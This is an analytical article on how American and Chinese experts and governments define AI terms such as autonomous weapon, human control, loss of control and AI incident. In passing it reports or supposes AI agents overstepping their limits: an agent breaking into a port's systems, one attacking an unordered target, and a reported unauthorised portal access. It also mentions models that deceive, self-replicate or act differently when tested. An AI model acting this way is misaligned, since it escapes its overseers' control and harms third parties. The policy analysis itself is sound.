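When the teams took up the first six terms in Munich in February 2024, they compared the definitions that their governments' agencies had published. They did not look for a "lowest common denominator", according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined the terminology group in 2023, said its purpose was to understand *why* the two sides define things differently. The teams probably also chose comparison for a practical reason, since unofficial experts cannot rewrite a Pentagon directive or a Chinese position paper.

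### What they published

The American list, which Brookings (2024) published on 30 August, draws mostly on Pentagon documents. The American experts warn that none of its definitions is official and that government policy will supersede them. The Chinese list, Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), has 26 numbered entries from military encyclopedias, national standards, a government working paper and other sources.

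Fourteen people wrote the Chinese list, including two professors at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels. One of the colonels, Xu Weidi, has also written about China's early experience of nuclear threats. The armed forces were therefore more directly involved in the drafting than in 2008, when nuclear scientists wrote the Chinese definitions and the PLA mainly reviewed them.

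The teams then proposed 20 risk-related terms in Munich in February 2025, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Both sides published their definitions in March. At their next meeting, in Dubai that November, they discussed the meaning of "loss of control", and each published an entry on it in January 2026. They were still clarifying the term in Munich that February, Tsinghua CISS (2026) reported. That was the 14th round of the dialogue, and the total was still 14 in June.

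### Comparing the entries

The table shortens the definitions of six terms. Two definitions differ in scope when one covers things the other leaves out, and in policy when a definition reflects what one side wants to permit or forbid.

| Term | American definition | Chinese definition | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Machines' ability to do tasks that normally require human intelligence | Theories, methods, technologies and systems that use digital computers to simulate and extend human intelligence | Wording |
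| Intelligent swarm | Robots or vehicles that coordinate to carry out a task | AI processors or servers under unified control; also, simple units that cooperate | Scope |
| Autonomous weapon | A weapon system that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated | No single definition; "unacceptable" and "acceptable" types | Policy and scope |
| Meaningful human control | Informed decisions, enough information to judge legality, tested weapons and trained operators | Human confirmation at critical points, including just before a strike | Policy |
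| Controllability | Ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output | Human judgement at every stage, so that people can direct or stop the system and remain responsible for it | Scope |
| Loss of control | Humans cannot direct or oversee a system | The system fails to pursue the intended objectives, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene | Scope |

The American and Chinese definitions of artificial intelligence differ in ways that would probably matter only in a legal dispute. The American one, from a 2018 Pentagon strategy, describes what a machine can do. The Chinese one, from a white paper on technical standards published the same year, also covers theories and methods. If the two countries restricted exports of "AI", a research paper could fall under the Chinese definition but not the American one. The difference would not affect a discussion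 of missile warning software.

The entries on swarms are much further apart. The American experts describe robots or unmanned vehicles that coordinate their actions. The Chinese experts begin with a national standard for "artificial intelligence clusters", which are collections of AI processors or servers, similar to a data centre. Chinese speakers use *jiqun* (集群) for both, which probably explains the mismatch. If a Chinese official proposed limits on "intelligent clusters", an American might reasonably misunderstand whether the limits applied to drones or data centres.

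Some American terms have no exact Chinese equivalent. In the US military, a "decision point" is a time and place where a commander expects to make a key decision. The Chinese experts clear up the difference in a note, which leaves nothing to negotiate. They say their nearest concept is decision-making itself, in which the commander receives orders, works out what the superior intends, judges the situation and decides what the troops will do.

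The two definitions of transparency show a disagreement over policy. Under both, people should be able to learn how an AI system works, but the Chinese experts add that transparency must not harm national interests. An official could cite this condition to withhold almost anything. The P5 glossary's definition of transparency has a similar loophole.

### A drone that hunts radars

Suppose an army has a small drone with an explosive warhead. An operator marks out a search area, limits the mission to two hours and sets the drone to attack air defence radars. The drone flies to the area, compares any signals it picks up with a stored library and dives at the first radar that matches. The operator doesn't have to approve the attack but can watch and call it off, except in the last few seconds of the dive.

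This is an autonomous weapon under the American definition because it selects and engages its target without further intervention. The operator can call off the attack, but the definition, from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, expressly includes systems that a human supervises and can override.

The Chinese entry is harder to apply. It quotes a working paper that China submitted to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2022. The paper proposes banning "unacceptable" systems, which have at least five characteristics, and regulating "acceptable" ones. The table applies these characteristics to the drone as described, to the same drone after an enemy has jammed its radio link, and to a jammed drone that also changes its own targeting rules as it learns during the mission.

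| Characteristic of an "unacceptable" weapon | Drone with radio link | Jammed drone | Jammed drone that learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can kill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the whole mission | No | Arguably | Arguably |
| Nobody can stop it once activated | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kills regardless of conditions and targets | No | No | No |
| Learns and expands its functions beyond what humans predict | No | No | Yes |

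None of the three versions meets all five conditions, so none is "unacceptable". The drone with a working link is probably "acceptable", although China wants humans to be able to intervene "at any time" and here they cannot in the last seconds. The jammed drones are not "acceptable", because nobody can intervene at all. They therefore fit neither category, and the entry does not indicate what China would do about them.

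Few weapons would meet all five conditions. A commander would have little use for a weapon that nobody could stop and that attacked regardless of the target, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. China could therefore support a ban on "unacceptable" weapons and give up very little. The American definition covers many more weapons. The Pentagon uses it to decide which rules apply to a weapon, but those rules do not ban the whole category.

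The effect of an agreement would depend heavily on which definition it used. If the two governments promised to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons, both could keep all three drones. If they promised to notify each other before exercises with autonomous weapons, an American officer would report the drone, but a Chinese officer could argue that it was an ordinary weapon with some autonomous functions.

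The two sides also define meaningful human control differently. The Chinese definition requires a human to confirm the attack at critical points, such as when verifying the target and just before the strike. Even the drone with a working link fails this test, because its operator can stop the attack but never has to approve it. It could pass the American test if the operator knew what was in the search area and had good reason to think the attack lawful, and if the army had tested the drone and trained the operator properly. So the Americans define autonomous weapons more broadly but have a less demanding standard of human control.

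Neither standard is official policy. The Chinese experts say that "meaningful human control" is not a military term and comes from academic papers. The American definition comes from two scholars, but the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" gives commanders wide discretion. A delegate who knew only the Chinese entry on human control would think China's position much stricter than its working paper suggests.

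### The risk terms

The American definition of controllability requires that people be able to understand how a system reaches its decisions. The Chinese definition is mainly about being able to direct the system, stop it and hold someone responsible. A military neural network that nobody can fully explain, but that an officer can switch off at once, is therefore controllable in the Chinese sense but hardly in the American one. The Americans use a separate term, "governability", for the ability to switch a system off. If an American complained that a Chinese system was not controllable, the Chinese might answer honestly about how quickly its operators could shut it down, which would not address the complaint.

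Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese entry on loss of control, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, so he proposed that loss of control occurs when either the system fails to operate as people intended or people can no longer oversee it effectively and intervene. The American definition has only the second condition. If supply software sent fuel to the wrong base because its designers gave it a poorly chosen goal, and staff noticed and corrected the error within the hour, the incident would be a loss of control under Li's definition but only a fault under the American one.

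This difference could cause trouble in a crisis. If Beijing reported that an AI system was "out of control," an American official might think nobody could shut it down, when the sender might only mean that it had malfunctioned. One extra sentence of explanation would prevent the confusion, but the sender might forget to include it.

Li also includes loss of control over *knowledge* of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, since terrorists might obtain that knowledge from an AI model. American researchers would normally call this misuse, because the model is doing what its user asks. The two sides are closer on the most frightening scenario. The American entry mentions deception, self-improvement and self-replication, and Li quotes TC260's 2025 framework on systems that copy themselves and compete with humans for control.

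Li suggests borrowing two legal tests that courts have used to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as funding or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Suppose an army plans an AI agent's operations against enemy computers, and the agent then shuts down a hospital that nobody told it to attack. By analogy, the army had overall control of the agent but not effective control of that attack, so a government that wanted to avoid blame would prefer the second test.

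The American experts also set numerical thresholds for risk. Their list defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a country's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, though not necessarily for good. An existential risk meets the same thresholds for the whole world. These thresholds are unusually low for an existential risk, since many researchers reserve the term for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover.

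The thresholds have odd results. Permanent harm to 60 million Americans, out of about 340 million, would fall short of the 20% threshold, but harm to 80,000 people in Iceland would meet it. A power cut that disabled half of a country's infrastructure for one day would seem to count as a catastrophe even if everyone survived. Such problems are easier to notice with numbers than with a word such as "severe".

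The American risk list includes "strategic stability", which both nuclear glossaries left undefined. The experts define it as an impermanent condition in which neither side has "a rational incentive to initiate the use of military force". This is broader than the usual Western definition because it covers conventional war as well as nuclear attack, but narrower because it leaves out arms races. By this definition, strategic stability would have broken down if China had good reason to think it could win a conventional war over Taiwan, even if neither country had any reason to fire a nuclear weapon first. Americans therefore have more than one definition of the term themselves, and an American delegate who learned this one would have to adjust it before a meeting on missile defence.

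### Parallel and joint glossaries

The main advantage of parallel glossaries is that neither side can veto the other's text. Unlike the P5, the Brookings and Tsinghua experts could publish plainly conflicting definitions of autonomous weapons, and readers can learn from the differences.

Parallel definitions can also reveal unexpected differences. If the teams had written a joint glossary, they might well have simply paired "swarm" with *jiqun*, as the scientists did with "strategic stability" in 2008. Because each side wrote its own definition, the glossaries show that one side was describing drones and the other servers.

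A parallel glossary does not settle these differences, however. Neither side had to compromise to publish its list, and the lists bring negotiators no closer to an agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Readers also have to open documents on two websites and find the differences without any notes. The American list does not give Chinese equivalents, so it is less useful to an interpreter than the 2008 book.

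Some differences may also come from the choice of sources. To define artificial intelligence, the Americans quoted a military strategy and the Chinese quoted a civilian standards paper. Two American agencies might define the term just as differently. Jacquelyn Schneider, an American participant from the Hoover Institution, said at the webinar that the United States had published policies on military AI while the dialogue was still waiting for comparable Chinese statements. Chinese experts looking for a public document to cite therefore often have to use a textbook or an industrial standard, which may not reflect the PLA's view.

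The AI teams could combine the two methods by using the 2008 entries with several meanings, such as the one for "strategic defence", as a model. Each entry would put both sides' definitions under one agreed translation and add a sentence on why they differ. Dong Ting says the teams discussed these reasons, but the published lists omit most of the explanations. New delegates will have to work them out again, as they do with the "assassin's mace".

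### Why AI terms are hard to fix

Nuclear experts could borrow much of their vocabulary from treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency. CISS complained in its interim report that AI has no unified international terminology and that this hampers talks on governing it. For autonomous weapons, the Chinese team had to rely on a government's opening position in unfinished negotiations, which the Americans were unlikely to accept as a neutral definition.

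AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. A 1960s definition of "second strike" is still usable. The first AI lists came out almost two years after ChatGPT, but neither had an entry for AI agents or for large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The American experts call their list a "living document" and added ten terms in less than 17 months. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the dialogue, argues in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that AI is developing faster than governments can follow, and has heard the same concern from Beijing.

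In another comparison with nuclear weapons, Edelman says that no state has a monopoly on AI. Companies and universities invented most of it. Even if American and Chinese officials agreed on what "loss of control" meant, a laboratory could still use the phrase differently in its safety reports, which might be the only evidence available after an accident.

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, go further in a 2025 Chinese journal article on what they call the trap of comparing AI with nuclear technology. They argue that the comparison hides differences in how the two technologies work and cause harm, and that treating US–Chinese competition in AI like the Cold War leaves out other countries and organisations. Their objection applies to Meserole's reasons for starting with two countries, since AI norms may not spread as he thinks nuclear ones did. But the two teams can still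 usefully explain their terms to each other even if nobody else adopts them.

Definitions of AI risk can also favour one side. In a September 2025 article for Tsinghua CISS, Dong Ting contrasted AI with climate change, which has measurable indicators and an increasingly solid scientific consensus. She described AI risk as "a blank canvas", so arguments about how to define it become a form of strategic competition. When Americans emphasise existential risk from the most advanced models, she wrote, they make American technology companies look like both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Her argument also applies to China, whose phrase "global public good" supports its own claim to a share in governing AI, though a phrase that suits a government's interests can still describe a real danger.

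AI terms are in some respects easier to agree on than nuclear terms. Engineers in both countries read the same research, and the entries on machine learning and neural networks show no disagreement that matters for diplomacy. The Chinese experts took their definition of an AI system's life cycle from an international standard. Governments have also had less time to get attached to their AI terms than China had with *weishe*.

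Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant who specialises in cybersecurity, said at the webinar that he expects more common ground on AI safety than on cyberspace, because AI safety is more technical and nobody wants AI to get out of control. Countries spent years discussing responsible behaviour in cyberspace, but they could not easily verify it and ended up accusing each other of breaking the rules. The glossary entries on loss of control partly support his view, since both sides fear it, but they draw its boundary in different places.

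*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) warns that unofficial US–Chinese meetings on advanced AI could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or accidentally reveal a country's capabilities. Glossaries compiled mostly from published documents carry about as little of this risk as joint technical work can.

### Claims for the exercise, and signs of use

Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining billionaire who founded the Minderoo Foundation, made the boldest claim for the glossaries. His foundation has funded much of the dialogue. He told the webinar that progress on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". He was referring to a statement that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima, Peru, in November 2024.

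The dates do not support his claim. The Lima statement came 11 weeks after the first lists, which have no entry on control of nuclear weapons. Brookings had already reported in April 2024 that participants agreed humans must make the final decision to use those weapons. They had evidently reached that understanding without a published glossary, and the later glossary was not a common one because it had no agreed definitions.

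Colin Kahl, who leads the American delegation and was a senior Pentagon official under Biden, was more careful. He said that participants in the dialogue had agreed on human control of nuclear launches and that the presidents later endorsed the same principle. The talks may have helped, but Kahl did not show that either president's staff got the idea from them.

Xiao Qian believes the dialogue achieved its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding and trust among the experts, though political tension limited its progress. This is plausible, but only the participants can really judge it. It is harder to say whether anyone else benefited.

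Critics have mostly questioned Track II talks in general and have published little criticism of the glossaries themselves. Ryan Hass, who runs the China centre at Brookings, has met scepticism about such dialogues inside and outside government. Edelman answers that officials have no time to hold 100-hour discussions or write 50-page studies, and need outsiders to explore ideas for them. Governments can then deny any connection with the results, which also makes it almost impossible to tell whether officials are using the glossaries.

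Neither government appears to have cited either list in public, though for a long time they had few occasions to. Their first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, took place three months before the lists came out. Hass called it "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda, a failure of preparation that a glossary would not have fixed. In September 2026, Xiao Qian wrote in *Foreign Policy* that the governments had held no formal AI dialogue since the Geneva meeting.

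Sun Chenghao, another member of the Chinese glossary group, proposes extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems "with high deterrence potential" in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He admits that somebody would first have to define which systems those are, and thinks experts could start on this in Track II talks. They might have to begin by defining "deterrence", which is presumably *weishe* in Chinese.

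## How the two governments word AI agreements

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on artificial intelligence. Within a day, Washington had called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing had called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments have also endorsed human control of AI and promised a channel for reporting AI "incidents". The two names are easy to reconcile, but "human control" and "incident" are harder because neither government has publicly defined either term.

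### Super intelligence or AI

The American text comes from a White House fact sheet released on 25 September, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese text is the seventh of eight items in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages, which are almost identical. Both describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel". The White House uses "SI" wherever Beijing uses "AI", and expects the next exchange "by" rather than "in" November. Officials probably negotiated a single text, and one side then changed the name of the technology.

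Trump calls all AI "super intelligence", a term he adopted after complaining on social media about the word "AI". On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use the new term. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged.

Specialists use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for a system that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised this sense in a 2014 book. A spam filter counts as "super intelligence" in the White House's usage but not in this one. Both senses appear in the ChinaTechNews article, which explains Trump's term and then quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

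If the two governments promised to notify each other before training a new "SI system", the promise would cover thousands of ordinary programs in the American government's sense of the term. It might cover nothing that either country had yet built in the specialists' sense, and a Chinese official who understood it that way could honestly report nothing.

Chinese texts have mostly avoided the problem by not translating the American term. A China Economic Net commentary published on 1 October calls the talks a *rengong zhineng* dialogue, using the ordinary Chinese term for "artificial intelligence". The literal translation of "super intelligence" would be *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), but Chinese writers already use that for superintelligence in the specialists' sense, so it would make Washington sound interested only in machines cleverer than people. *Rengong zhineng* conveys what the Americans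 meant, though Chinese readers would not learn from it that the American term had changed.

The governments also differ over whether they agreed on the name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". In Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice and that the parties could talk further "to seek consensus". That suggests they had not reached one, and China's English text uses "AI" throughout. The White House probably overstated the agreement, unless the Chinese delegation had accepted the term for American documents only. A one-line note that SI means AI would be enough to prevent confusion.

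### Which decisions humans must control

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the commitment, so later officials on either side can cite it. AI Safety in China credits the commitment to the official AI talks held in Geneva that May.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose software that watches for missile launches misidentifies a satellite rocket as an attack, and officers tell the president that there are ten minutes to respond. If the president orders retaliation, a human has controlled the decision, but based on a software error. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He proposes more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks,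 and wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control too.

China now uses much broader wording. Xi told Trump in September that "AI must be kept under human control", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). This wording applies to hospital software as much as to missiles, but it doesn't specify who must be in control, when, or with what power to intervene. The Brookings and Tsinghua experts had to consider all three questions when they defined human control of weapons.

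The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC about a more specific agreement between the presidents. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

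The table applies these wordings to six decisions. The answers are interpretations, since neither government has published any.

| Decision | Lima statement (2024) | "Always under human control" (2026) | Bessent: "any military decisions" | Bessent: "major" actions or operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launching a nuclear weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judging whether a radar signal is a missile attack | No | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
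| Starting a bombing campaign with conventional weapons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sending one drone to destroy one radar | No | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Breaking into an enemy's computers | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the scale |
| Cutting off power to part of a city to prevent a wider blackout | No | Yes | No | No |

The difference between Bessent's "any" and "major" could determine whether the agreement covers most uses of military AI or very few. Armies make far more small decisions than large ones, and commanders are most likely to want to automate the small ones. A commander might also call a drone strike routine when the country it hit considers it major.

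Being "involved" may also require less than being in control. Bessent referred to decisions "that SI makes", so, read literally, the machine could decide and a human could merely take part. An officer who approved a list of 200 targets in a minute would be involved. So would an officer who started an operation and left the software to run it, if the rule applied only to starting the operation.

A reported near miss in the spring of 2026 shows that human involvement guarantees little. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on what the two countries discussed, retells the story from CNN. An intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior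 analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN had four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. If the senior analyst had been away, American troops might have boarded the ship because of an AI error, even though humans were involved at every stage.

It is also uncertain what the presidents agreed in Shenzhen. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Bessent had led the American side in the AI talks, so he was in a good position to know, but he was speaking on television and listing the trip's achievements. China's phrase is compatible with his account but does not confirm it. For now the agreement rests on an American official's description of a conversation,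 so it carries less weight than the Lima statement, even though it covers more.

The two governments can also agree on human control while disagreeing about who should ensure it. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. In September, a foreign reporter suggested to the Chinese foreign ministry that the new dialogue looked closer to the narrow American approach, which concentrates on safety and warnings. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, repeated China's position on the UN and said China was also willing to talk to Washington directly, Sputnik's Chinese service reported.

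### Incidents without a definition

Neither government has publicly defined an AI incident. The Chinese term in the China Economic Net commentary, *rengong zhineng shijian* (人工智能事件), is no more precise, because *shijian* can mean any event or incident, whereas *shigu* (事故) means an accident.

Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Huxiu describes the proposed threshold as a "serious national security threat" and says the two sides had not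 settled who would decide whether an incident met it, or whether either side could set the threshold alone.

Before the summit, Chinese experts had raised the question of who sets the rules. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on safety incidents but said China would not accept risk assessment frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Beijing could therefore reject an American definition even if it were technically sensible.

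The reporting threshold would determine how busy the channel was. Huxiu cites a Stanford University count of 362 AI incidents in 2025. It also cites CLTR, a British research group that had recorded 1,664 cases of AI systems getting out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July, or about ten a day worldwide. If officials reported every such case, they might overlook the one that mattered, but if they waited for deaths, the warning would often come too late to prevent retaliation.

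Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for use "in time of emergency", without defining an emergency. In 1971 they added a duty to notify each other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. This wording set a fairly clear threshold and covered events whose cause was still unknown. An AI agreement could easily cover unexplained incidents too, but a clear threshold would be harder to set because AI incidents have no single obvious sign of danger like a nuclear detonation.

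### An agent in a foreign port

ChinaTechNews reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. A similar incident between the United States and China could be much more dangerous.

Suppose an American freight company uses an AI agent to track late shipments. The agent runs on a Chinese model that anyone can download. It finds that a Chinese port keeps its schedule behind a login page, breaks in to read it, and accidentally shuts down the port's cranes for 40 minutes. Nobody told it to break in, and the freight company doesn't notice until nine hours later. The Chinese navy also uses the port, and the engineers there can see only that someone in the United States has attacked it.

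The table gives two possible rules for each question a definition would have to settle.

| Question | One possible rule | Another possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Report deaths or lasting damage: no report | Report any break-in that disrupts essential services: report |
| Intent | Report accidents only: report once investigators know the cause | Report accidents, attacks and unexplained events: report at once |
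| Military use | Report incidents on civilian systems only: unclear, since the navy uses the port | Report both civilian and military incidents: report |
| Who must report | The country that developed the model: China | The country where the agent was running: the United States |

The last row shows a problem with Bessent's wording, in which each side would warn the other about *its* models. Taken literally, this would require China to notify Washington of a break-in at a Chinese port. This could realistically happen because many foreigners use Chinese models. According to Huxiu, Chinese models handle about three times as much text each week as American ones on OpenRouter, a popular service that gives developers access to models from many companies. A rule based on where the agent was running would work better here, though a single agent can run on computers in several countries.

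The American government also cannot report an incident until it learns of it. The port will have been looking for its attacker for nine hours before the freight company notices, and the company may then consult its lawyers before telling the government. For the channel to be useful, each government would need domestic rules requiring companies to report such incidents quickly.

Intent is difficult for a different reason. If a government were automatically excused whenever it said "nobody ordered this," its intelligence agency could attack the port and blame a runaway agent. The United States could support its explanation by sharing the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, but these might be secret if the agent belonged to the military. It would be more practical to use the definition only to decide which events a government must report, and to settle blame later. A government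 could then send the first message before anyone knew the cause.

Separating civilian and military incidents raises the question of which officials should answer. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism. Bessent, the US trade representative Jamieson Greer and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the talks, and none of them commands troops. The two militaries have separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. If the port's operators report a civilian incident while naval officers treat it as an attack, Washington could receive contradictory messages.

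The near miss involving an American military system and a Chinese cargo ship would be an even harder case. Nothing happened to the ship, and reporting the incident would have meant telling Beijing about a secret operation that the Pentagon had just cancelled. A definition that included near misses would give both countries the most useful warnings, but their militaries would probably resist it.

### Proposals and the November talks

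Chinese experts asked for practical rules before the September summit. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun suggested naming the responsible departments, specifying which incidents require notification, and holding regular discussions between officials and technical experts. He expected each side to need to coordinate several departments. Zhou Bo, also of Tsinghua, wanted clear conditions for when one side should contact the other.

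American experts were more willing to start without a full set of rules. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers a discussion at Brookings on 6 October. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the two sides would start with limited information about worrying incidents, including cases already in the news, and share more over time. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges could improve safety without binding limits on either country. For example, engineers could compare ways of testing models that behave differently when they detect a test.

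James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control for now as a model for AI agreements. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control negotiations need. He preferred standards and guidelines.

Chan's method would help with the definition, since officials could discuss ten known incidents and mark the ones they would have wanted to hear about. They might agree on eight without agreeing on any general wording. But news reports seldom include military mistakes, and a list based on past cases could miss a new kind of failure. Sun and Zhou's rules would still be necessary for an urgent warning.

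Chan hoped the November round would make the dialogue regular and give the two sides some way to communicate about fast-moving cross-border incidents, and he considered both feasible. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent on 11 November saying the dialogue had begun, but six days later EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming. By early December neither government appeared to have published an outcome, a definition of "incident" or a date for the channel to open. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

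### When vague wording helps

Vague wording made it easier to start the talks. "Risks and benefits related to AI" is broad enough for Beijing to include American restrictions on chip exports, which TC260, the Chinese standards committee, lists among the risks of AI. Greer said those restrictions were not on the agenda. If the two governments had first had to agree on a list of risks, a dispute over chip exports might have kept the talks from starting. China attended even though American agencies had accused six Chinese companies in early September of copying American models by training on their output.

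Using two names for the dialogue also caused almost no difficulty. Trump got his term into the American text, China kept its own, and both sides knew what the talks were about.

The phrase "human control" is useful as a statement of intent, but it would be a poor basis for accusing either government of breaking a promise. If an American drone attacked a ship after an officer had chosen the search area, Washington could say that a human was involved and Beijing could say that AI had been out of human control. Both might be right by their own wording. The Lima statement avoids much of this problem because it applies to one familiar decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, though outsiders cannot easily check how either country makes it.

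Vague wording would do the most damage in the incident channel. An American official who learns that an American AI agent has entered a Chinese network has to decide quickly whether to report it. Without a rule, waiting for instructions may be the safest choice for that official's career. Meanwhile, Chinese officials would be deciding how to respond to the break-in, and they could take Washington's silence as a sign of guilt.

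A strict definition also has a drawback, since officials might use it as an excuse to keep quiet about anything just below the threshold. To reduce that problem, the governments could let either side use the channel for any AI event that worries it, but require reports for a short list of serious ones. The list could start with break-ins that disrupt essential services and any AI failure that the other side might mistake for a military attack.

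The two governments would also have to agree to answer each other's calls. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, although both men knew what it was about.
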